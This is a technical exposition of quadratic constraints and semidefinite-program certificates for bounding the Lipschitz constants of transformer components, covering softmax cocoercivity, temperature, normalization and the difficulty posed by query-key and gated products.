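# Quadratic constraints for attention, softmax and normalization layers

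## Quadratic constraints and the parts of a transformer

A quadratic constraint is an inequality, quadratic in the input and output of a function, that holds at every input. Control engineers use these inequalities to prove that a system with nonlinear parts is stable, or that its output never exceeds a fixed multiple of its input. They usually replace each nonlinear part with an inequality it satisfies, rather than analysing it exactly, and prove the result for every function that satisfies the inequality. Such a proof is called a certificate. Its bound may be loose because it covers more functions than necessary, but a computer can search for it efficiently. Around 2018 researchers began to use the method on neural networks, mainly to bound how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly.

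Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Quadratic constraints suit some parts of a transformer well and others hardly at all, so this section describes the parts before the method.

### The transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of d numbers. Stacking the vectors of n tokens as rows gives an n × d matrix X. A series of blocks revises X in turn, and a final linear map turns the last row into scores for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 blocks and d = 768.

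Within a block, attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, writes out the GPT-2 block token by token. In matrix form it is

X′ = X + Σₕ fₕ(N(X)),  X″ = X′ + F(N(X′)),

where each fₕ is an attention head (GPT-2 small has 12 per block), F is the feed-forward layer, and N is a normalization that acts on each row. The leading X and X′ are the residual connection: a sublayer adds its output to what was already there and does not replace it.

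A head has learned matrices that map every token to a query, a key and a value. The logit for tokens i and j is the inner product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the query's dimension. It scores how much token i should draw on token j. Softmax exponentiates each of token i's logits and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to d dimensions.

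The query and key matrices enter the logits only through their product, so one can merge them, as Ataei does, into a single d × d matrix A that also absorbs the division by the square root. The value matrix and the final map merge in the same way into a matrix V. The whole head is then

f(X) = softmax(XAXᵀ)XV,

with softmax acting on each row of the n × n matrix of logits. In GPT-2 small the queries have 64 dimensions, so A is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64. Biases need no separate treatment, because appending a constant 1 to every token turns them into ordinary weights. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which restricts token i to itself and the tokens before it. Llama-style models (Llama is Meta's family of open models) add rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. A then varies with the distance between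 two tokens, a complication that the formula leaves out.

X occurs three times in f, twice inside the softmax and once outside. This repetition matters more than the exponentials do. Ataei proves that the hard part of certifying a head is the product of a varying query with the keys, and that softmax on its own is comparatively easy to handle.

Normalization rescales each token to a standard size. The older variant, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama uses, skips the mean:

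N(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε),

where γ is a learned vector, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The original transformer normalized after each sublayer. GPT-2 and nearly all later models do it before, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), as in the block above.

The feed-forward layer used to be a linear map, a fixed scalar function applied to every coordinate (the activation function), and another linear map. Shazeer, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), replaced the first half with a product of two linear maps, one of which passes through the activation function. In the variant called SwiGLU a token x, written as a row, becomes

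F(x) = (Swish(xG) ⊙ xU)D, with Swish(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ),

for learned matrices G, U and D. The factor Swish(xG) acts as a gate that lets each coordinate of xU through or holds it back. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

Many language models use this block or a close variant. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined the 164 language-model architectures with a date of addition in the Hugging Face transformers library, the main public collection of model code, and found that 47 reuse core blocks from Llama's code. This partly reflects the library's coding conventions, but the line-by-line differences are also small. Qwen3 adds a normalization of queries and keys, OLMo 2 moves the normalization to the output of each sublayer, and Gemma replaces Swish with a similar function. The bigger change is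 that models now use full attention in fewer of their layers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, describe hybrid designs as mainstream. In Qwen3.5, only one layer in four uses full attention, and the other three are recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. OLMo 3 has the same ratio but uses attention over a short sliding window in the other layers. A certificate for f(X) therefore covers a part that most models still contain, though in some of them only in a minority of layers.

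### Constraints on functions and on signals

Take a function F with input x and output y = F(x), and stack the two into one column vector (x; y). Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, give the standard definition: F satisfies the quadratic constraint of a symmetric matrix M if

(x; y)ᵀ M (x; y) ≥ 0 for every x.

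The oldest useful example is the sector bound. Suppose the graph of a scalar function lies between the lines y = αx and y = βx. Then y − αx and βx − y never have opposite signs, so

(y − αx)(βx − y) ≥ 0,

which is quadratic in x and y. The lines here cross at the origin, but any fixed point of the graph will do. The plain gain bound ‖y‖ ≤ g‖x‖ is a quadratic constraint too, namely g²‖x‖² − ‖y‖² ≥ 0.

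A sector bound relates each point of the graph to one reference point and leaves the relation between two nearby points open. The function x·sin²(x) stays between the lines y = 0 and y = x, yet its slope grows without limit as x grows. To rule that out one constrains differences. Write Δx for the difference between any two inputs and Δy for the difference between the outputs. An incremental quadratic constraint is the same inequality as before, applied to the pair (Δx; Δy), for every choice of the two inputs. For a scalar function whose slope between any two points lies between α and β, it reads

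(Δy − αΔx)(βΔx − Δy) ≥ 0.

Engineers call such a function slope-restricted. ReLU, the activation function max(0, u), and tanh both have slopes between 0 and 1. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) has slopes between 0 and 1/4. Swish dips slightly below zero before it rises, and its slopes run from about −0.10 to 1.10. Many papers define slope restriction only for α ≥ 0, but the inequality also works with a negative α.

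A constraint may also hold on only part of the input space. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, base their method on such local constraints. For inputs between −1 and 1, for instance, the slope of tanh is at least 0.42, so a certificate that covers only those inputs can use a narrower range of slopes.

Integral quadratic constraints, or IQCs, carry the idea over to signals that unfold in time. The framework comes from Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, and *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) traces its roots to earlier work by Yakubovich and Zames. If v(k) is the input at time step k and w(k) the output, the simplest IQC is

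Σₖ (v(k); w(k))ᵀ M (v(k); w(k)) ≥ 0,

with the sum running over all steps and the signals having finite total energy. (In continuous time the sum becomes an integral, hence the name.) Single terms may be negative as long as the total is not. M, the multiplier, need not be a constant matrix either. It can be a filter that combines values from different times, and engineers then usually write the inequality in terms of frequencies. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) constructs filters of this kind for a whole layer of ReLUs, and with no memory they reduce to ordinary quadratic constraints.

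One pass through a transformer involves no feedback over time, so constraints without memory are enough for much of the analysis. The analysis has to consider signals over time once the model's output returns as its input, as it does whenever the model generates text. The distinction between these cases is not sharp, though. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat the layer number as time and analyse an ordinary feed-forward network as a system whose rules change at every step.

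### From constraints to a certificate

Suppose the goal is to prove some quadratic inequality q₀ ≥ 0 about a network, where q₀ depends on the network's input, its output and perhaps signals in between. The nonlinear parts supply inequalities already known to hold, q₁ ≥ 0, q₂ ≥ 0 and so on. Now look for weights t₁, t₂, … ≥ 0 such that

q₀ − t₁q₁ − t₂q₂ − … ≥ 0

for all vectors whatsoever, including combinations of signals that the network could never produce. If such weights exist, q₀ is at least a sum of nonnegative terms on every combination that the network can produce, and the proof is complete.

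The left side is a single quadratic form, which is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue. That matrix depends linearly on the weights, so finding the weights is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem for which reliable solvers exist. Finding such weights proves the property, but the property may still be true if the solver finds none.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so an upper bound is the realistic aim. The paper's method, LipSDP, became the model for a lot of later work.

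Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, where x is now a column vector and φ applies an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 to each coordinate. Change the input by Δx. The biases cancel, the inputs of the hidden units change by W₀Δx, and their outputs change by some vector Δz. The goal is ‖W₁Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², which says that √ρ is a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Each hidden unit i supplies the slope constraint Δzᵢ((W₀Δx)ᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0. Give it a weight 2tᵢ and collect the numbers tᵢ in a diagonal matrix T. The recipe then asks for

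ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₁Δz‖² − 2ΔzᵀT(W₀Δx − Δz) ≥ 0 for all Δx and Δz.

With the sign reversed, as Fazlyab and colleagues write it, this is the matrix inequality

```
[ −ρI        W₀ᵀT      ]
[ TW₀     W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T   ]   ⪯  0
```

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The solver minimizes ρ over all admissible ρ and T.

The scalar case fits on the back of an envelope. Let f(x) = w₁φ(w₀x), with both weights nonzero and a single multiplier t. Writing a for Δx and b for Δz, the condition becomes

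ρa² − 2tw₀ab + (2t − w₁²)b² ≥ 0 for all a and b.

It holds exactly when 2t > w₁² and ρ(2t − w₁²) ≥ t²w₀², so the smallest ρ for a given t is w₀²t²/(2t − w₁²). Since (t − w₁²)² ≥ 0, the fraction t²/(2t − w₁²) is at least w₁², with equality at t = w₁². The best multiplier is therefore t = w₁², which gives the bound |w₀w₁|. With w₀ = 3 and w₁ = 2, the bound is 6 at t = 4, 6.36 at t = 3 and 6.93 at t = 8, and there is no bound for t ≤ 2. The bound |w₀w₁| is exact for ReLU, because the function has slope w₀w₁ on one side of zero.

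Multiplying the sizes of the two weights would have given |w₀w₁| at once, without any optimization. The method starts to pay with a second hidden unit. Consider

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

a small network that comes close to the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. The product of the norms of its two weight matrices is √2 · √2 = 2. LipSDP does better. With b₁ and b₂ for the changes of the two hidden units and t₁ = t₂ = 1, the left side of the condition is

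ρa² − (b₁ − b₂)² − 2b₁(a − b₁) − 2b₂(a − b₂) = ρa² − 2a(b₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + b₂)²,

and at ρ = 1 this is the perfect square (a − b₁ − b₂)². So 1 is a valid bound, half of what the norms give. The steepest slope of f is in fact about 0.93.

Up to a change of signs, this is the network that Pauli, Koch and colleagues built in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) to expose an error. Fazlyab and colleagues had also allowed matrices T that couple pairs of hidden units, and called that version the most accurate. In this example the coupled constraint becomes −2(b₁ − b₂)² ≥ 0, which is false whenever the two units change by different amounts. With this constraint, the program wrongly certifies an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant for a function that varies. The theorem still holds for diagonal T, but valid non-diagonal multipliers need more care. *Lipschitz Continuity in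 Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still refers to the faulty lemma for the set of allowed T.

The error also undermines Fazlyab and colleagues' finding that the coupled version came very close to a simple lower bound on the true constant. Their results with one weight per hidden unit are unaffected. On networks with five hidden layers, trained to classify handwritten digits, these bounds were tighter than those of two rival methods. Computing the bound for a single layer of 3,000 hidden units took about 12 minutes on a 9-core processor. A network of 500 layers with 100 units each took about as long, but only after the researchers split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which loses accuracy at every split. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP and its successors as far less scalable than multiplying norms. The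 2024 method of Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer handles convolutions, pooling, residual connections and linear state-space layers, but not attention.

### Incremental constraints and Lipschitz constants

Which functions can enter such a certificate at all? For incremental constraints there is a short answer. Split the matrix of the constraint into blocks, so that it reads

ΔxᵀPΔx + 2ΔxᵀSΔy − ΔyᵀRΔy ≥ 0,

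and suppose that the output block −R is negative definite, that is, every eigenvalue of R is positive. Then the function has a finite Lipschitz constant.

To prove it, let r > 0 be the smallest eigenvalue of R, let s be the norm of S, and let p be the largest eigenvalue of P, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The constraint implies

r‖Δy‖² − 2s‖Δx‖‖Δy‖ − p‖Δx‖² ≤ 0.

For a fixed Δx the left side is an upward parabola in ‖Δy‖, so ‖Δy‖ cannot exceed its larger root:

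‖Δy‖ ≤ ((s + √(s² + rp))/r) · ‖Δx‖.

The factor in front of ‖Δx‖ is finite and does not depend on the two inputs, as the claim requires. As a check, the slope constraint 2Δy(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0 has p = 0, s = 1 and r = 2, so the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Conversely, if a function has Lipschitz constant L, then L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs. This is an incremental quadratic constraint whose output block is minus the identity. Hashemi and colleagues note that the two statements are equivalent. So a function satisfies some incremental quadratic constraint with a negative definite output block exactly when it has a finite Lipschitz constant.

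Without the condition on the output block, a quadratic constraint need not imply a Lipschitz bound. For example, the function x³ never decreases, so it satisfies ΔxΔy ≥ 0 everywhere, but it has no Lipschitz constant. The output block in that constraint is zero, and the constraint does not limit the size of Δy.

By this equivalence, a transformer part without a global Lipschitz constant admits no such constraint, whatever the multiplier. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reports, from earlier work by Kim and colleagues, that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. Obtaining a constraint for attention in that setting requires changing the layer or restricting the inputs to a region. A part that does have a Lipschitz constant automatically satisfies a constraint, so the useful question is how much more the constraint captures than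 the Lipschitz constant alone.

Both tanh units in the two-unit network have Lipschitz constant 1. If a certificate uses only the resulting constraints, b₁² ≤ a² and b₂² ≤ a², it allows b₁ = a and b₂ = −a. The network's output then changes by 2a, so no choice of multipliers can give a bound below 2. The slope constraint also prevents a unit's output from moving in the opposite direction to its input, which excludes this case and lowers the bound to 1.

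Direction also matters for the two residual connections in a transformer block. If we know only that g has Lipschitz constant 1, the best bound on the Lipschitz constant of x + g(x) is 2. If we also know that g is a scalar function with slopes between −1 and 0, then x + g(x) has slopes between 0 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

Quadratic constraints can describe a function almost completely. Vahedi Noori and colleagues worked out every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. They used facts that a slope range misses, for instance that a ReLU with input x and output y always satisfies y(x − y) = 0, because y is either zero or equal to x. Only two functions meet all of these constraints, the ReLU layer itself and its mirror image −φ(−x). The constraints can't exclude the mirror image because a quadratic form takes the same value when all signs flip. They also derived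 the complete set of incremental constraints. For a layer of n units, though, the complete set involves 2ⁿ conditions, each requiring a quadratic form to be nonnegative on all vectors without negative entries, which is itself hard to check. In practice, they use a relaxation that a semidefinite program can handle. It gave tighter bounds than the usual constraints on two examples that they call academic.

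## Softmax as the gradient of a convex function

ReLU and tanh act on each coordinate separately, so a range of slopes describes them well. Softmax mixes its inputs, so raising one logit raises that token's weight and lowers all the others. Softmax still satisfies a constraint that works much like a slope range, because it is the gradient of a convex function.

### The Jacobian and its eigenvalues

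The convex function is log-sum-exp,

lse(z) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)),

a smooth approximation to the largest logit, which it exceeds by at most log n. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 it is about 2.41. Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and that is the i-th softmax weight. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, built their analysis on this fact. They came to softmax from game theory, where it models how a player chooses among strategies with different payoffs.

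Write σ(z) for the vector of softmax weights and p for its value at a given z. Differentiating again gives the Jacobian, the matrix of the derivatives of each weight with respect to each logit:

J = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and its other entries are −pᵢpⱼ. For any direction v,

vᵀJv = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)²,

which is the variance of a random number that equals vᵢ with probability pᵢ. A variance is never negative, so J has no negative eigenvalue and log-sum-exp is convex.

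The variance also gives the upper bound. Let a and b be the smallest and largest entries of v. The variance is at most the mean squared distance from any fixed number, and choosing the midpoint of a and b bounds it by (b − a)²/4. Since (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2‖v‖² when there are at least two logits, vᵀJv ≤ ½‖v‖². Every eigenvalue of J therefore lies between 0 and 1/2.

The value 1/2 is reached only when two entries each have weight 1/2 and v points from one to the other. With two logits, this happens whenever they are equal. With more than two, softmax can only come close to 1/2, because it never gives an entry exactly zero weight. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) gives an example with ten logits, two of them 0 and eight of them −20. From that point, a small step in the steepest direction changes the weights by 0.49999995 times the length of the step.

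At many other points softmax is much less steep. If n tokens share the weight equally, the largest eigenvalue is 1/n, and it tends to zero as one token takes all the weight. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that this eigenvalue is at most p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎), where p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the two largest weights. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, this formula gives 0.386, and the exact value is 0.371. On attention weights from a large vision transformer, the bound was off by 3.5% on average, while the simpler bound 2p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎) was off by 85%.

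### The Lipschitz constant in different norms

Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2 in the Euclidean norm, by the eigenvalue bound, but much of the literature has used 1. Gao and Pavel arrived at 1 by dropping the subtracted square from the variance and bounding what remains, Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ², by ‖v‖². Their bound is valid but twice the true constant, so a certificate that uses it is loose. Nair lists eight later papers that also assume 1, and one that reports 1/4, which is too small and could make a certificate false.

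Nair's result covers every ℓp norm, including the sum of absolute values (ℓ₁) and the largest absolute value (the max norm). In the max norm, the size of J is its largest row sum of absolute values. The absolute values in row i sum to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2, with equality when pᵢ = 1/2. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, had already written out this sum but bounded it only by 1. Because J is symmetric, 1/2 also bounds its size in the ℓ₁ norm, and a classical interpolation inequality extends the bound to the norms in between.

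Ataei measures the two sides differently. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect on the weights, so he measures a change of logits by its range, the largest entry minus the smallest, and proves

‖Δσ‖₁ ≤ ½ · range(Δz) ≤ ‖Δz‖∞.

For example, if no logit changes by more than 0.1, at most 0.05 of the total weight moves from some tokens to others, regardless of the number of tokens.

| Norm of the logit change | Norm of the weight change | Constant | Source |
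|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Euclidean | 1 | Gao and Pavel |
| Max | Max | √n | Gao and Pavel |
| Any ℓp | The same ℓp | 1/2 (tight) | Nair |
| Max | ℓ₁ | 1 (tight) | Ataei |

Gao and Pavel's √n comes from converting their Euclidean bound to the max norm. For 10,000 tokens, √n is 100, but the true constant is 1/2.

Trained models reach the steep points. Nair took attention logits from GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and perturbed them slightly at random. The largest ratio of weight change to logit change was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. Such ratios may be easy to reach in a model with a causal mask, because the second token of a prompt attends to only two positions, so two nearly equal logits are enough.

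### The cocoercivity constraint

A Lipschitz constant limits how far the weights move but leaves the direction open. The Baillon–Haddad theorem of 1977 supplies the direction. It states that if the gradient of a convex function has Lipschitz constant L, then

⟨Δy, Δx⟩ ≥ (1/L)‖Δy‖²

for any two inputs, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. A function with this property is called cocoercive. Being a gradient of a convex function is essential here. The function −x/2 has Lipschitz constant 1/2, but its output always moves against its input.

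Bauschke and Combettes (2009), in *The Baillon-Haddad Theorem Revisited*, give a very short proof for functions with continuous second derivatives. For softmax it runs as follows. The eigenvalues of J lie between 0 and 1/2, so those of 4J − I lie between −1 and 1. But 4J − I is the Jacobian of the map 4σ(z) − z, which therefore has Lipschitz constant at most 1:

‖4Δσ − Δz‖² ≤ ‖Δz‖².

Expanding the square, cancelling ‖Δz‖² and dividing by 8 leaves

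⟨Δσ, Δz⟩ ≥ 2‖Δσ‖².

This is an incremental quadratic constraint on the pair (Δz; Δσ), with the matrix

```
[ 0      ½I  ]
[ ½I    −2I  ]
```

*A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* (2026) uses the same matrix, with a general 1/β in place of the 2, to prove that accelerated gradient methods are stable. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the constraint implies 2‖Δσ‖² ≤ ‖Δσ‖‖Δz‖, so it still gives the Lipschitz bound with constant 1/2.

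What it adds is easiest to see geometrically. The Lipschitz bound places Δσ in a ball of radius ½‖Δz‖ around zero. Dividing the inequality for 4σ(z) − z by 4 places it in a ball of half that radius, centred at Δz/4. Consider the map z − σ(z), in which softmax counteracts its own input. From the Lipschitz constant alone, the best bound on this map is 1.5. With cocoercivity,

‖Δz − Δσ‖² = ‖Δz‖² − 2⟨Δσ, Δz⟩ + ‖Δσ‖² ≤ ‖Δz‖² − 3‖Δσ‖²,

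so the bound is 1.

In an attention head, each row of logits has its own constraint, and a certificate can weight each constraint separately. Entries within a row must share a weight, at least in this simple form, because the inequality does not hold entry by entry. For example, if z₁ rises slightly and z₂ rises a lot, the first softmax output can fall even though z₁ rose.

Bauschke and Combettes also prove a local version of the theorem for any open convex region. One such region is the set of logits at which one particular token has more than 0.9 of the weight. It is convex because the condition is equivalent to keeping a sum of exponentials of logit differences below 1/9. The largest eigenvalue there is at most 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the factor 2 in the constraint rises to about 5.6. If a certificate can show that a head's logits stay in this region, it can use this constraint, which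 is nearly three times as strong.

### Temperature

Many applications divide the logits by a temperature τ > 0 before applying softmax. The weights are then σ(z/τ). Substituting Δz/τ for Δz in the constraint and multiplying by τ gives

⟨Δσ, Δz⟩ ≥ 2τ‖Δσ‖²,

and the Lipschitz constant becomes 1/(2τ). Nair and Gao and Pavel write λ for 1/τ, so the constants appear in their papers as λ/2 and λ. Nair also tested this scaling on the control policy of a simulated cart that balances a pole. With two actions and τ = 1/4 the theoretical limit is 2, and the largest ratio he reports is 1.9996.

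Dividing by the square root of the query dimension in attention acts as a temperature τ. In GPT-2 small, τ is √64 = 8, so softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/16 with respect to the raw inner products of queries and keys. Training can undo this by making queries and keys longer, which is one reason some designs control the temperature explicitly. As τ tends to zero, softmax approaches a function that puts all the weight on the largest logit. That function jumps when another logit becomes the largest, so the Lipschitz constant of softmax grows without limit as τ shrinks.

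### Two exact facts

The softmax weights sum to one, so the entries of Δσ sum to zero. Softmax also satisfies σ(z + c**1**) = σ(z) for every number c, where **1** is the vector of ones.

Without the equations, a certificate covers behaviour that softmax never shows. For example, if all three logits rise by 1, the weights do not change. But Δz has length √3, so the Lipschitz bound allows the weights to move by 0.87. The cocoercivity constraint allows the same movement if each weight rises by ½. Adding the zero-sum fact to cocoercivity rules this out. When Δz = c**1**, the inner product ⟨Δσ, Δz⟩ is c times the sum of the entries of Δσ, which is zero, so the constraint forces Δσ = 0. Cocoercivity and the zero-sum fact therefore imply the shift fact, whereas a Lipschitz bound and the zero-sum fact do not.

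Both facts are visible in the Jacobian, since J**1** = 0. Applying the eigenvalue bound only to the part of v that sums to zero gives

J ⪯ ½(I − **11**ᵀ/n),

meaning that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017) attributes this bound to Böhning and uses it for classification with many classes. In a semidefinite program, the simplest way to use the zero-sum fact is to describe Δσ by n − 1 free coordinates instead of n. The solver then never considers changes that break the rule.

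The zero-sum fact also makes a stronger inequality available. The Baillon–Haddad theorem holds for other norms as well, since, as Wachsmuth and Wachsmuth (2022), in *A simple proof of the Baillon–Haddad theorem*, note, the original covers general Banach spaces. Combined with Ataei's constant of 1 from the max norm to the ℓ₁ norm, it gives

⟨Δσ, Δz⟩ ≥ ‖Δσ‖₁².

The entries of Δσ sum to zero, so ‖Δσ‖₁² is at least 2‖Δσ‖². This inequality therefore implies the Euclidean one, but it is harder to use because ‖Δσ‖₁² is not a quadratic form. It is the maximum of (±Δσ₁ ± … ± Δσₙ)² over all choices of signs, so expressing the inequality with quadratic constraints takes one for each choice. Opposite choices give the same square, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints, far too many for a long context.

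Programs also use the shift fact to prevent overflow. In 16-bit half precision, exp(x) overflows once x passes about 11, so programs subtract the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating, as Blanchard and colleagues describe. In floating-point arithmetic, the two facts hold only up to rounding errors, which a certificate for exact arithmetic does not cover. Blanchard and colleagues' worst-case error bound for the basic algorithm, without the subtraction, grows in proportion to the number of entries n and in half precision becomes useless at about 2,048 entries. Typical errors grow more slowly, roughly with √n under a probabilistic model of rounding.

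### Choosing an operating point

ReLU and tanh map zero to zero, and quadratic constraints on the input and output themselves, rather than on differences, usually rely on this. Softmax maps zero to the uniform distribution, whose entries are all 1/n. At z = 0, such a constraint involves only the output block of its matrix, so softmax violates it if that block is negative definite. For the same reason, softmax violates the gain bound ‖σ(z)‖ ≤ g‖z‖ however large g is.

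The remedy is to pick an operating point z\* and measure both sides from there. Fixing one of the two inputs in the incremental constraint gives

⟨σ(z) − σ(z\*), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 2‖σ(z) − σ(z\*)‖²,

which is a sector bound centred on z\*. With z\* = 0 and the logits 2, 1 and 0, the left side is 0.575 and the right side 0.354. (The ℓ₁ version gives 0.441 on the right.)

In a feedback loop, the natural operating point is an equilibrium, a state at which the loop stays put. Gao and Pavel analyse such a loop. A player keeps a score for each strategy, turns the scores z into probabilities x with softmax, and receives a vector of payoffs u that depends on x. The scores then drift towards the payoffs, ż = u − z, where ż is the rate of change. To measure the distance to an equilibrium z\*, they use the gap between log-sum-exp and its tangent at z\*. With u\* for the payoffs at equilibrium, this gap changes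 at the rate

−⟨σ(z) − σ(z\*), z − z\*⟩ + ⟨σ(z) − σ(z\*), u − u\*⟩.

With a temperature τ, σ(z) here means σ(z/τ), and log-sum-exp is rescaled to match. Cocoercivity makes the first term at most −2τ‖σ(z) − σ(z\*)‖². In rock-paper-scissors the second term is zero, because swapping the two players' moves reverses the sign of the payoff. At any temperature, the gap shrinks until the player chooses each move with probability 1/3.

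An argument from gain alone proves less, because it works only if the bound on the gain around the loop is below 1. The payoff matrix of the game has norm √3, so the tight constant gives a bound of √3/(2τ), which is below 1 when τ > 0.87. The older constant requires τ > 1.73. Gao and Pavel ran their simulation at τ = 1, where only the tight constant is sufficient.

Their proof works with either constant, since any positive factor in the cocoercivity constraint is enough. The tight constant allows a larger second term. With it, the proof still holds when that term is positive, provided the term stays below 2τ‖σ(z) − σ(z\*)‖² by a fixed fraction. With the older constant, this limit would be half as large.

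The incremental constraint holds for every pair of inputs, so it holds when one of them is an equilibrium z\*, even if z\* is not known in advance. This is useful for a language model, where the operating point changes with the prompt.

### Two classes

With two logits, the first weight is the logistic function s(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) of the difference d = z₁ − z₂, and the second is 1 − s(d), so everything above reduces to statements about a scalar function.

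The Jacobian is s(1 − s) times the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2s(1 − s), which reaches 1/2 at d = 0. There J equals Böhning's upper bound exactly. The weights change by Δs and −Δs, so they sum to zero, and a common shift of the logits leaves d unchanged. The inner product ⟨Δσ, Δz⟩ is ΔsΔd, and 2‖Δσ‖² is 4(Δs)². The cocoercivity constraint becomes

Δs(Δd − 4Δs) ≥ 0,

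which is the slope restriction for slopes between 0 and 1/4, the exact range of the logistic function. Gao and Pavel's constant would give slopes up to 1/2. With a temperature the upper limit is 1/(4τ). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* also lists 1/4 for the logistic function and 1/2 for softmax, and both are right. If the two logits move apart by equal amounts, d changes by √2 times the length of Δz, and the pair of weights moves by √2 times Δs, which turns 1/4 into 1/2.

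The two-class case also shows that centring the sector on an operating point can narrow it. At d\* = 4, the first weight is 0.98, and the steepest line from that point to any other point on the logistic curve has slope 0.145. The sector centred there therefore runs from 0 to 0.145 instead of from 0 to 0.25, and it holds for every d.

All these constraints are loose for large changes. The straight line s = ½ + d/4 satisfies the slope restriction, as the logistic function does, so a certificate has to allow for the line too. If d goes from −10 to 10, the line rises by 5, but a weight can change by at most 1.

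## Query-key products and gated units

Softmax satisfies a useful constraint over all logits, but a transformer computes the logits by multiplying queries and keys, which both depend on the input. Each coordinate of a gated feed-forward layer is also a product of two input-dependent factors. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which introduced the first verification algorithm for transformers, identifies such products as a difficulty that ordinary feed-forward networks don't have.

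### Why a product has no global constraint

The product y = qk of two numbers has no gain bound that holds for all inputs. When q = k = t, the output is t² and the input (q, k) has length √2·t, so the ratio of output to input is t/√2. This ratio is about 7 at t = 10 and 707 at t = 1,000.

In fact no useful quadratic constraint of any kind holds for all inputs. Suppose that a symmetric matrix M makes the quadratic form nonnegative at every point (q, k, qk). Pick nonzero numbers q, k and u, and multiply both factors by t = u/(qk). The new point is

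(tq, tk, t²qk) = t·(q, k, u).

Scaling a vector by t only multiplies its quadratic form by t², so the form is also nonnegative at (q, k, u). Since u was arbitrary, the form is nonnegative by continuity at any three numbers, whether or not the third is the product of the other two. Such a constraint therefore gives no information about the product. Incremental constraints fail in the same way, because one of the two inputs can be zero.

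However, if the vector also contains a constant 1, the quadratic equation 1·y − qk = 0 describes the product exactly. This equation can't produce a global gain bound, because none exists, but several of the methods below start from it and add inequalities that limit q and k.

### Gated units

In a gated layer, g and u denote matching entries of the two linear maps xG and xU. Besides SwiGLU, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* lists the bilinear unit gu, ReGLU with max(0, g)·u, GEGLU with a similar smooth gate, and the original GLU, which multiplies u by the sigmoid of g. With g = u = t, the bilinear unit again gives t², and SwiGLU gives t²/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is 99.995 at t = 10. ReGLU and GEGLU also grow quadratically when the gate is positive, so none of these four has a global gain bound.

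GLU multiplies u by the sigmoid of g, which lies between 0 and 1, so the output's magnitude is at most |u|. But GLU has no global Lipschitz constant unless g and u are multiples of each other. Near g = 0 the sigmoid has slope about 1/4, so a small change δ in g changes the output by about uδ/4, and u can be arbitrarily large.

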